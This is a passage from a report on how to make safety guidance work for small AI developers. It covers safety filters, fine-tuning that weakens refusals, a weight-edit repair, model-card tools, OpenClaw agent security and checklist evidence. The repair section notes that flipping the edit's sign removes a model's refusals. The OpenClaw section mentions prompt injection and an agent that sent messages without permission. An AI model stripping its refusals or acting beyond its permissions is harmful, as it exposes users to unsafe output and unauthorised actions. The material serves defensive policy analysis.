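A toolmaker can also warn people when they misuse a library, without redesigning it. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto so that it checked for weak encryption whenever a programmer ran their code. If it found any, it printed a red warning with the file and line, an explanation of the danger, secure code to copy and instructions for turning the warning off.

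The researchers compared the modified and original libraries in an online experiment with 53 developers. Eight of the 11 solutions that triggered a warning ended up secure. Only one of the 22 solutions that used the original library and contained similar mistakes, but received no warning, ended up secure. Overall, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the modified library and 26.9% with the original.

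The overall comparison is less reliable than the result for warned developers. About 78% of people who started with the modified library dropped out, compared with 55% in the other group. Only five of the dropouts had seen a warning, so the warnings were probably not why people left. Still, the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in skill. The modified library also warned about only half of the insecure solutions, because the researchers had not written a warning for every mistake.

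Even so, the method has a large advantage over a guide because the warning reached people who had not gone looking for security advice, when they could act on it. A fine-tuning program could similarly run a short safety test when training ends and show the developer which answers had become worse.

### What comes with an open-weight model

Companies that release open-weight models already try to help the people who build on them. Meta's responsible use guide for its Llama models, for instance, advises developers to check a model's inputs and outputs. Meta also publishes Llama Guard, a family of models that do those checks. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) describes how such a model reads a user's message or another model's answer and returns a safety label that a program can act on.

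OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, is a filter that applies a policy the developer writes in ordinary language. OpenAI developed it with help from ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools so that small organisations don't each have to make their own. *OneShield* (2025) compares several of the many other filters, including Google's ShieldGemma and NeMo Guardrails. ShieldGemma scored higher than Llama Guard at detecting harmful content. NeMo Guardrails keeps a conversation on topic using rules that the developer has to keep up to date.

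To use a filter, the solo developer with the cookery model would have to:

1. choose one that covers her users' languages and the harms she is worried about, and accept its licence;
2. find a computer that can run it alongside her own model;
3. write code that sends each user's message to the filter before her model sees it;
4. send her model's answer through the filter before the user sees it;
5. decide what to show when the filter objects;
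6. test the whole system on both harmful and harmless questions.

The second step could be expensive, because even the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion parameters, compared with her model's 3 billion. Some versions of Llama Guard are much smaller, though. A more basic problem is that the filter protects people only where she runs it, such as on a cookery website. If she just uploads her model to a hub, people download it without the filter, and each of them has to repeat the six steps.

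Filters can work very well on the harms they target. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter called Jev in front of a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73.2%). With it, the model answered 17 (2.4%), but refusals and other non-answers to 250 harmless prompts rose from 3 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). A less strict setup, which also reviewed the answers to about 8% of prompts, let through 5.6% of the harmful prompts and left 4.0% of the harmless ones unanswered.

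Those harmless test prompts were written to look dangerous. Most cookery questions don't look dangerous, so the developer's users would probably see fewer mistaken refusals, though "How do I kill a lobster?" might cause one. She is more worried about an answer that recommends putting dried kidney beans straight into a slow cooker. A general filter may well let that answer through because it contains no threats, sex or weapons. She could use gpt-oss-safeguard to write a rule about beans, but only if she already knew about the danger.

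There don't seem to be any published figures on how many small developers use these filters. Researchers can't count filters the way they count model cards, because a filter usually runs on the developer's own server and leaves no trace on the hub. Download totals for Llama Guard would not help much, since they include downloads by researchers and large companies.

Participants in the Columbia Convening, a San Francisco meeting on open models, looked for gaps in this set of tools. François and colleagues report a shortage of safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound. They also report few defences against prompt injection for agents, and too few ways for the people most affected by AI to influence the tools. New uses also appear faster than tools can cover them. For example, speech-to-text software in medicine had added made-up treatments to patients'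 records.

The meeting took place in November 2024, and developers have more filters to choose from now. But the shortage of defences for agents matters to the volunteer maintainer, because finding time to install a defence against prompt injection won't protect his users if nobody has built a reliable one.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

A company usually trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. The cookery developer then trains that model on several thousand recipes and answers. Her examples contain helpful answers and no refusals, and training on them changes some of the weights that produced the refusals. She can therefore unintentionally make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though none of her data is harmful.

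Han and Takahashi review earlier research that found this effect with harmless training data. One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a small change can get the model past the point where it would have refused. Han and Takahashi then tested public fine-tunes of two small models against the versions that the original companies had trained to follow instructions. The table shows the average change in points out of 100, with negative numbers meaning worse.

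| Ability | Llama, 1 billion parameters (8 models) | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters (4 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Resisting requests for help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

A fall of 4.9 points means roughly five more unsafe answers for every 100 harmful prompts. One of the eight Llama models is the raw version from before Meta's instruction training, which scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average fall is 3.1 points. The sample also includes a few models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, so it doesn't represent ordinary hobby projects well.

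A developer can't tell from the subject of her training data how fine-tuning will change a model's safety. One Llama model fine-tuned for writing code became about three points worse at resisting harmful requests, while another Llama fine-tune became six points better. Among the four Qwen fine-tunes, the change ranged from 13 points worse to 18 points better, and all four refused more harmless requests than the original model did. Most solo developers don't run tests that would show these changes.

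### A repair without retraining

Han and Takahashi's repair, the Safety Direction Adapter, is a small file that a developer adds to a fine-tuned model. Someone has to make it only once for each base model:

1. They run the original, safety-trained model on several thousand harmful and harmless prompts and record the activity inside it.
2. They subtract the average activity for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction, v, which they scale to length 1.
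3. They use v to calculate a change to some of the model's weights and save it as an add-on.

The add-on changes a table of weights W by ΔW = λv(vᵀW), where v is the safety direction, a vector of length 1, and λ sets the strength. This gives vᵀ(W + ΔW) = (1 + λ)vᵀW. The main version uses λ = 0.2 on these small models, which makes the weights' output along the safety direction 20% stronger and leaves their output at right angles to it unchanged. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single graphics card, and the add-on then works on any fine-tune of the same base model.

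On the Llama models, the repair raised resistance to harmful requests by 8.5 points on average, more than had been lost. The average over all four abilities recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost, with little change in knowledge or in answers to harmless requests. On Qwen, the repair recovered about 36% of the overall loss, but gains in safety came with larger declines in the other abilities. Han and Takahashi didn't test the repaired models against attackers who adapt their prompts to get round the repair.

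Publishing the file carries another risk. Setting λ to −1 in the same formula removes the signal completely, and earlier researchers have used that kind of edit to stop models from refusing. The file would save someone who wanted to do this a little work, though anyone with the original open-weight model can calculate the direction in minutes.

This job suits a hub or a base-model company. It could publish one tested add-on for each popular model and have fine-tuning software attach it automatically. The cookery developer would then not need to understand the mathematics, but somebody would still have to check that the repaired model hadn't started refusing ordinary cooking questions, such as those about lobsters.

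### Model cards written by a language model

Software could take over some of the documentation too. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) introduces MCGenie, which writes a model card from files a developer already has. It gives a language model the research paper about the model, its configuration files and a card template that describes each section. The language model then fills in the template with the relevant information.

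The researchers used MCGenie to generate cards for 48 models that already had good ones, then compared the two sets. Twenty-six of the generated cards (54%) were entirely correct. The rest typically had a mistake in one section, often because the language model had speculated or cited a source that didn't support the statement. The generated text was close in meaning to the human-written cards overall, but less so in sections that need judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

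These were easier cases than the cookery model. The researchers chose from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, kept only those with cards of at least 1,000 words and excluded all fine-tunes. A model's paper was by far the most useful source, while configuration files added little. The cookery developer has no paper, so MCGenie would have to write her card from configuration files.

Some of the information isn't in any file. MCGenie might find the number of parameters in the configuration, but not that the developer meant the model for adults who already cook, or that nobody has asked the model about home canning. A language model could easily fill the gap with a plausible sentence about consulting a professional. The card would then look finished, and the developer would be less likely to notice what was missing.

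This is the main objection to automatic documentation. It is a good objection for the sections on use and risk, but weaker for plain facts, such as the carbon figures that training tools write. MCTidy, a second tool by Toma and colleagues, suggests how to avoid making a card look more complete than it is. It uses a language model to rearrange an existing card to fit the template, with instructions to write "Not available" wherever the original has no information. If a hub did the same for safety tests, a parent could at least see that nobody had recorded any.

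### OpenClaw and its defaults

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read a person's email, change files, run commands and install add-ons called skills. One programmer started it in late 2025, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, with over 360,000 stars. By then it had many contributors and was no longer a small project, but it shows how quickly a volunteer's tool can outgrow its security work. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. The second wave, of 150 advisories, arrived while the project was still merging fixes for the first.

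Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw's default network setting was unsafe. Techzine, reporting on research by the security company SecurityScorecard, wrote that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default and that more than 40,000 copies were reachable from the internet. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that OpenClaw accepted connections only from the computer it ran on by default. Censys still found 21,639 reachable copies on 31 January 2026.

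Both accounts may be partly right. OpenClaw's *Security* page says that an ordinary installation accepts only local connections, while container images accept outside ones by default. (A container image is a packaged copy of a program, often run on rented servers.) *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of the exposed copies it identified were on cloud or hosting services, so most were probably deliberate server installations. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that most copies still required an access token, so strangers couldn't necessarily use the copies they could reach.

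In March 2026, OpenClaw changed a default. Until then, users could install an add-on even if the built-in scan found dangerous code in it. According to the OpenClaw (2026) release notes, the program now blocks the installation if the scan finds a critical problem or fails to run. To install the add-on anyway, users have to type an override with "dangerously" and "unsafe" in its name.

Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful installations this prevented, which depends partly on how good the scan is. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) checked scanners on OpenClaw's public skill registry against a human-reviewed reference standard and found that they caught between 22% and 61% of the problem skills. If the built-in scan performs similarly, it would miss between 39 and 78 of every 100 dangerous add-ons.

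Counts of exposed copies are too inconsistent to settle the matter. According to longform.social, the number fell from 135,000 in February to 63,070 at the end of March, but the two figures come from different counting methods. *ASTELD* (2026) cites more than 500,000 for late March, about eight times the longform.social figure.

Other defaults remain permissive. In its documentation, OpenClaw calls unrestricted command execution "the chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups". This default makes the agent more convenient, but users may not expect what it can do. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) includes a user report of an agent that began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

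A new default also doesn't protect people who don't update. Techzine reports that most of the exposed copies were running versions older than a security fix from 29 January. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found that people who had exposed Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, to the internet very rarely upgraded it. In the example of 100,000 installations, if only 30% of people updated and 20% of those turned the protection off, the protection would cover 24,000 installations. That is still more than the 10,000 whose owners followed the advice, but far fewer than the 80,000 it would cover if everyone updated.

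Small projects may be hard to reach except through the platforms and tools they build on. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested public servers that give agents access to tools and found that 91.8% had no login layer based on OAuth, a common standard. About 42% of the confirmed servers disappeared between two scans roughly three days apart. A guide is unlikely to reach developers whose projects last only a few days, but they could still get a login check through their starter code.

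### When people remove the safeguard

The deepfake project's members pointed out that anyone can remove a restriction from open code, and the same is true of open weights. But a default can help the cookery developer, who isn't trying to make her model less safe, and many others who would never have thought to add a safeguard.

OpenClaw illustrates a harder problem, which is that people who mean no harm also remove safeguards. An agent that accepts only local connections isn't much use to someone who wants to reach it from a phone. OpenClaw's documentation recommended a secure tunnel for this, but some users found it easier to put the agent directly on the internet. The programmers who struggled with Keyczar were in a similar position. Users will keep a safe default for longer if the safe way of doing the job is also the easy one, so the toolmaker has to provide an easy tunnel as well as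 a local-only default.

### Who gets to choose

If a few companies set the defaults, they also decide what millions of people can easily do. A filter that wrongly refuses questions about sexual health would refuse them in every application that used it, and one flaw in the filter could expose all of those applications to the same attack. Partly for this reason, participants in the Columbia Convening wanted safety tools to be decentralised and to reflect different cultures and languages.

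Leaving the choice to developers doesn't remove that power, though. Google's search ranking already affects which code programmers copy, and Hugging Face's card template affects what developers write. It is probably better for such companies to choose defaults openly, publish the error rates and let people change the defaults. Gpt-oss-safeguard's custom policies and Han and Takahashi's removable add-on leave developers more choice than a hub that sets conditions for publishing a model.

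Platforms also need a reason to do the work. Much of the benefit goes to other people, as it does for the developer who gets $5 from a model card that helps strangers. François and colleagues write that concern for reputation often leads developers to add safeguards where regulation is missing or unsettled. A hub may therefore act faster on a fault that makes the news than on one that harms a few people at a time.

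Upstream companies can't do all of the work either. The maker of a base model can train it to refuse requests for weapons, and a hub can attach a repair when fine-tuning weakens those refusals. But the base model's maker may not know that the cookery model exists, so the woman who trained the cookery model will probably have to test its answers about kidney beans herself before the public uses it.

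## Does shorter guidance get followed more, and does it still protect?

Shortening safety guidance can get many more people to follow it and still leave the public less safe. If people skip guidance because it takes too long, the solo developer with the cookery model might finish a list of three tasks when she would never start on ten. But some of the seven missing tasks may have prevented harm.

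### When a shorter list protects more people

The protection that guidance provides is roughly the share of developers who follow it multiplied by the share of avoidable risk it removes for those who do. For example, if a ten-item list removes 60% of the avoidable risk and 10% of developers follow it, it removes 6% of the risk across all developers. If a three-item list removes only 30% but 40% of developers follow it, it removes 12%.

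The shorter list provides more protection overall only if uptake rises by a larger factor than protection per adopter falls. In this example, protection per adopter halves, so uptake has to more than double, from 10% to over 20%.

The choice of items matters as much as the number. These three provide half the risk reduction of the original ten. If all ten were equally useful, any three would remove only 18% of the risk, and with 40% uptake the short list would remove 7.2%, hardly more than the long one. The gain would also disappear if half of the 40% filled in the form without doing the work, because the risk removed would drop from 12% back to 6%.

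A shorter list may also lower the standard for the most careful developers. If the one in ten who would have done all ten tasks now stop at three, the protection they provide halves, from 60% to 30%. An author could avoid this by keeping the other seven tasks as an optional second part. If the original 10% do everything and another 30% do the first three tasks, the total protection is 10% × 60% + 30% × 30%, or 15%. This only works if the second part doesn't deter people from doing the first.

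These percentages are only illustrative, but other fields have some real ones.

### A hundred-page pack for small kitchens

The UK's Safer Food, Better Business pack is for caterers like those Yapp and Fairman visited, many of whom struggled with hazard analysis. The Food Standards Agency developed it to help small businesses meet their legal duty to have documented procedures based on HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point), the standard form of hazard analysis.

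Before opening, an owner works through sheets called "safe methods" and adapts them to the business. After that, the Food Standards Agency expects her to review the sheets regularly and fill in a diary every day, noting anything that was unusual or went wrong.

The pack is simple but long. West Norfolk Council's *Special edition food and safety newsletter* (2026) warns owners that the full version has over 100 colour pages, which may be costly to print at home. East Suffolk Council's *Safer food, better business* page offers a printed copy for £24 and says the words "HACCP" and "hazard" don't appear in the pack. The agency removed the jargon and much of the analysis. A café owner doesn't have to work out how bacteria might grow in cooked rice, because somebody has already done so and written down a safe way to cool it. Caterers, retailers and childminders have separate packs, so she can skip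 the rules for other trades.

It is hard to say how much the pack achieves, because no published figures seem to separate its effect on illness from those of the law and inspectors' visits. The agency also tells owners that completing the pack will help them get a better hygiene rating, so they have a reason to fill it in however easy or hard it is. A full diary doesn't prove daily use either, since an owner can write the whole week's entries on Sunday evening.

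Still, the pack shows that a long document can be less work to follow than a short one. A single page with the instruction to "assess the risks of your model" could take the cookery developer a weekend, while a much longer document with ready-made test questions could take her only an afternoon.

### Five controls and few certificates

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, is much closer to a short list. It covers five technical controls against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, limits on who has access, and protection against malware. An organisation that has all five can apply for a certificate.

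According to the government, organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But only about 3% of businesses in its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024* said they adhered to the scheme. Even if the controls caused the whole difference in claims, U × R would be 3% × 92%, or just under 3%.

The 92% is probably too high as an estimate of R. A firm that applies for a certificate is likely to have someone who looks after its computers, so it might make fewer claims anyway. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019) provides some more direct evidence. Jose Such and colleagues worked through 200 known vulnerabilities and judged that the five controls would fully or partly deal with nearly all of them. That supports the choice of controls, but it doesn't show how well a busy office manager carries them out.

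Low uptake after ten years is some evidence against the view that length is the main obstacle. Only about 12% of businesses in the 2024 survey had heard of the scheme, which limited uptake to about 12% at most. The 3% uptake figure may also understate how many firms use the controls, since around a fifth reported measures in all five areas. Many of these firms apparently found the controls useful but did not want a certificate or did not know that one existed.

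### Why the surgical checklist worked in some hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For instance, staff confirm who the patient is and later count the instruments and sponges.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight cities introduced a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals.

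| | Eight cities, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The falls in the eight cities were large and statistically significant, but neither fall in Ontario was. The Ontario figures are consistent with a drop in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with a drop close to the earlier study's, which was nearly half.

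One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals completed the checklist without following it. The province required them to report how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. In an accompanying editorial, the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many teams were probably not really using it. In the eight cities, local teams had introduced the checklist with training and support. Researchers watching operations there found that the share in which staff took all six of the safety steps they measured rose from 34% to 57%, which is far below Ontario's reported rate but based on direct observation.

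The earlier study could also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals may account for part of the fall, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were there. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die to begin with, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

In a later trial in Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, which makes the checklist harder to dismiss altogether. The most plausible explanation is that the checklist works when a team uses it to check something, and that a reported uptake of nearly 100% is weak evidence that teams do.

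An AI checklist for people who work alone would lose part of this mechanism. A nurse who hears a surgeon skip an item can speak up, but a volunteer who maintains an AI agent alone has nobody to challenge him if he ticks "permissions reviewed" without reviewing them.

### When everything is a top priority

Someone has to decide which items stay on a short list, and experts often disagree. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) collected 1,264 documents of online security advice, found 374 different recommended behaviours in them, and had 1,586 users and 41 security professionals rate the advice.

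Most users found most of the advice at least somewhat clear and felt they could act on it, but there was too much of it. The professionals considered 89% of the behaviours effective. Between them, they named 118 as among the five they would recommend first, which is nearly a third of the entire list.

Rewriting all 374 tips in plainer English would hardly help, because clarity was not the main problem. Picking five for a shorter document is also risky without good evidence, since they could easily be the wrong five. The study's ratings were opinions about what works, and Redmiles and colleagues did not measure how many attacks each behaviour prevents.

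AI safety has a shorter record of incidents to draw on than computer security. A guidance author deciding whether a cookery model should be tested on children's questions or on home canning has little data on which area causes more injuries. In the earlier example, a well-chosen three-item list removes 30% of the risk and an arbitrary one removes 18%, so not knowing which items matter most could by itself cancel most of the advantage of a short list.

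### Australia's move from ten guardrails to six practices

Australia's government has already shortened its AI guidance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set out ten guardrails over 29 pages, plus introductory chapters and worked examples. In October 2025, six practices replaced the guardrails, which the department says responds to industry's wish for "clearer, simpler and more actionable advice". The department now marks the old standard as no longer in use and calls its replacement Essential AI Practices, as does the National AI Centre's web page, *Essential AI practices*.

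The new guidance cut the number of headings more than the amount of work. NAIC lists 30 numbered actions under its six practices, marks 13 of them "Getting started", and advises organisations to begin across all six practices. NAIC has a longer implementation version for those that want step-by-step instructions. The new guidance still covers most of the old subjects, including testing, human control, complaints and information from suppliers. It also addresses developers, whereas the 2024 standard concentrated on organisations that use AI.

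Record-keeping is a good place to see what changed.

| | Guardrail 9, 2024 | Action 4.1, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Keep records showing that the organisation has adopted the guardrails and complies with them | Keep a register of AI systems and how the organisation uses them |
| Contents | An AI inventory and consistent system documentation | Any system the organisation built or bought, including AI inside other software |
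| Purpose | Let third parties assess compliance | Record what AI the organisation has and uses |

The new item is longer, at about 70 words compared with 40 in the old standard's summary, but it is easier to act on. Suppose the creator from the earlier example uses an image generator, a video editor with AI features and a chatbot for client emails. She could list all three in NAIC's register template in 15 minutes. To follow guardrail 9, she would first have had to work out what an outside assessor might accept as proof.

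However, the register doesn't show whether she tested any of the tools or told her clients about them. NAIC still tells organisations to document every activity they carry out, but mainly so that they can review their own work. An outsider checking compliance has less evidence under action 4.1 than under guardrail 9.

Because the rewrite kept so much of the content, R may have changed very little. If so, even a small rise in uptake would make the rewrite worthwhile, but this does not show whether uptake rose.

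### What Australian firms were doing before and after

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) is the best baseline. In April and May 2025, about five months before the change, the research company surveyed 418 organisations that were using or introducing AI. A third said they had the ten-guardrail standard in place. 49% said they kept comprehensive documentation of AI development, and 32% said they kept structured records of AI use. Those records are probably the closest match to the new register.

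An organisation's claim to have an AI standard was weak evidence that it followed responsible AI practices. Among the lowest-scoring organisations, 81% said they had some AI standard or guideline, yet the group had carried out an average of only four or five of the survey's 45 responsible AI practices. Across the whole sample, 58% were highly confident they could step in when a system went wrong, while 23% had put specific oversight measures in place.

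The survey also suggests that lack of staff is not the only reason firms leave practices undone. On average, firms with 20 to 99 employees had carried out 13 of the 45 practices, and firms with 1,000 or more had carried out only 16. The larger firms may have had more AI systems to look after. Fifth Quadrant did not survey firms with fewer than 20 employees, so the comparison leaves out the people with the least time.

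A later set of results cannot show what effect the new guidance had, because organisations chose whether to take part. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that nearly 250 organisations assessed themselves with an online version of the index and scored 44 out of 100 on average. The survey average was 43, and Fifth Quadrant takes the match as a sign that 44 is a fair national figure. But the two groups differed in other ways. In the self-assessment, 31% of organisations fell into the lowest band and 21% into the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey, and 53% had engaged their leadership on responsible AI, compared with 28%.

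Fifth Quadrant runs a monthly survey for NAIC that includes small firms and has at least 400 respondents each time. Saadeldin (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reports that 43% of small and medium firms used AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of the firms using AI checked its outputs before they affected customers. Far fewer told customers about their use of AI or had a formal process for complaints, although both are "Getting started" actions in the new guidance. Those that checked outputs may simply have wanted to avoid embarrassing mistakes.

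Another "Getting started" action is to write an AI policy. Vido (2026), in *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses*, cites a survey by the accounting software company MYOB in which 85% of small and medium firms had no formal AI policy. This figure overstates the problem, because a firm that doesn't use AI hardly needs a policy. If every firm with a policy belonged to the 43% that use AI, the share of users with one would be 15/43, or about 35%. The two surveys differ, so this is only a rough upper estimate.

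The National AI Centre's *AI adoption tracker* follows responsible AI practices among small firms over time, and could show changes in particular actions such as disclosure. Even a clear rise or fall would be hard to interpret, because new users pull the average down. In the 2025 index, organisations with less than four years' experience of AI scored 42, and those with more scored 54. If many firms adopt AI in the same year, the average could fall even if the guidance helps everyone who reads it.

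### Checklists and prompts for people who build AI

Besides shortening guidance, a writer can arrange it to fit the reader's work. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist that would suit their jobs. The checklist follows a product from the first idea to changes after launch, so that a team reaches each item while it can still act on it.

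The practitioners Madaio and colleagues worked with thought a checklist could make occasional, informal checks routine and support a lone colleague who kept raising fairness. They also worried that teams would treat it as a box-ticking exercise. Their main concerns were about the workplace, such as whether a manager would allow time for the work. The researchers did not test whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems. A solo developer has no colleagues to persuade, and she would need a version that fits into her spare time rather than a company's launch process.

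DocML comes closer to that. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) describe the tool in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They built it for computational notebooks, where many data scientists write and run their code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one when the user points at its title, and links to good examples. It also points out any empty sections when the user tries to export the card. Like the encryption warnings for programmers, it appears while the person is working.

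The researchers randomly gave the tool to eight of 16 participants. They asked all 16 to improve a poor model card, then to build a new model and update the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

| | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The result on ethics is encouraging but weak. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics regardless of group, chance alone would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three also got access to the tool only at the end of the second task. Their comments varied too, with one participant discussing how the model might affect two groups of people and the other two noting that it used race and ethnicity as inputs.

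As the second row shows, DocML did not help people find the three errors each of them had been given, which were places where the card contradicted the code. People with DocML also tended to add fewer new sections. The tool seems to have shifted their limited attention towards context and ethics. That may be a good trade, but a card that mentions ethics is not obviously safer if its data description is wrong.

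Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not properly test prompting, because they had just told both groups about model cards. A developer outside the study would get no such reminder and would also have to install the tool. Bhat and colleagues found that hardly anyone on GitHub used Google's Model Card Toolkit, which fills in statistics from a developer's code and had been available since 2020.

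### How much a prompt adds outside the laboratory

Nudges, small changes such as a reworded letter or a text reminder, often do much less in ordinary use than in published experiments. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials that two American nudge units had run, mostly for government agencies. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

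About 70% of the gap came from selective publication, which small trials made worse. In a small trial, only a large measured effect is statistically significant, and trials without significant results often go unpublished. The nudge units' figures, by contrast, included every trial they had run. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in what the two groups of trials tested.

These numbers make the earlier example look optimistic.

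| Change in uptake | Ten items (R = 60%) | Three items (R = 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: 10% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Plus 1.4 points: 11.4% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Plus 8.7 points: 18.7% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Plus 30 points: 40% | 24.0% | 12.0% |

If cutting the list works only as well as the average published nudge, the three items remove 5.6% of the risk, less than the 6% that the ten items removed without any prompting. Reminding people about the long list would work better than shortening it.

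However, cutting a list is a bigger change than rewording a letter. It can save hours, and DellaVigna and Linos studied very few changes of that kind. Their averages also come from subjects such as vaccination and tax, with different starting rates. The comparison still shows that an author who removes half of the protection needs a very large rise in uptake to make up for it, and should have some evidence for expecting that rise.

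A better option is to reduce the work without reducing the protection. For example, ready-made test questions for the cookery model would save the developer ten hours without lowering R. The food pack takes this approach, and the EU's simplified documentation form for small firms might too, if it leaves out mainly paperwork.

### A trial that would settle it

None of these cases tests how the length of AI guidance affects both uptake and harm. A model hub could run that experiment fairly cheaply. Hugging Face, for instance, could randomly assign new publishers to start with the current fourteen-section model card template, three safety questions, the same three questions followed by an optional longer part, or a blank page.

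The hub should assign the template versions at random by publisher rather than by model, because a publisher who sees the short version once may reuse it for their other models. Readers who don't know which version a publisher received would judge whether each card is specific and true. Because these judgements would show only which template produces better-looking cards, the researchers would then test the models themselves with questions that the developers had not seen.

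The necessary size depends heavily on the question. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the approximate numbers are:

| What the trial should detect | Rates to compare | Publishers per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uptake doubles | 10% and 20% | 200 |
| Uptake rises as much as in the nudge units' trials | 10% and 11.4% | 7,600 |
| Fewer models have a serious fault | 28.2% and 26.4% | 9,600 |

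The last row assumes that 30% of models would have a serious, avoidable fault without any guidance. The long list then removes 6% of those faults and the short one 12%, as in the example at the start. Detecting such a small difference takes nearly 50 times as many publishers as detecting a doubling of uptake. This is probably one reason researchers so often measure uptake rather than harm. A hub with millions of models could still find enough publishers, and software could run most of the test questions.

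The researchers should also report results separately for the few models that people actually download. A card can protect someone without improving the model, for example by telling a parent not to rely on it for canning advice. To measure that, the researchers could show parents the different cards and see which of the model's answers they would still trust. Publishing the plan beforehand, and the results whatever they are, would guard against the selective publication that DellaVigna and Linos found in journals.

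## Do requirements change what small actors do?

Even with shorter documents and better prompts, a developer can still do nothing. A requirement can carry a penalty for not complying or block her from publishing until she complies, and these two methods have different effects.

In the earlier example, a model card cost the developer of the cookery model $33 of her time and brought her $5. If a law fined people $500 for leaving it out, writing the card would still leave her worse off unless the chance of a fine were above 5.6%, since ($33 − $5) / $500 = 0.056. A platform gate is a condition that a site requires people to meet before they can publish, so she couldn't publish there without writing the card. She would write it if publishing there were worth more than $28 to her, and otherwise she would not publish there. On this reasoning, people will often ignore an unenforced law, while a gate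 will make most of them comply and drive some away.

### What EU law asks of the solo developer

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly those that can do many different tasks. Providers must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

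The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. In its guidelines on these models, the Commission (2025) suggests that fine-tuning makes someone a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. Computing grows in proportion to the amount of training text, so if the company trained the cookery model's base on 9 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 3 trillion. The developer used 7.5 million, so she would need 400,000 times as much text to reach it. Even then, she would have to document only her own changes.

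The exemption for open-source models therefore matters mainly to the makers of base models. It spares them both sets of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large users to get a separate licence. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the most capable category.

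Exempt providers must also publish information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. Most model cards on Hugging Face leave this information out. Hugging Face's guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, comes with an interactive app that helps developers find out which duties apply to them.

The cookery developer takes on new duties if she builds a website where people can chat with the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish an AI system, such as a chatbot, from a model that someone uploads by itself. The provider of a chatbot must tell users that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark the chatbot's text in a way that software can detect. Open-source systems are not exempt from either duty.

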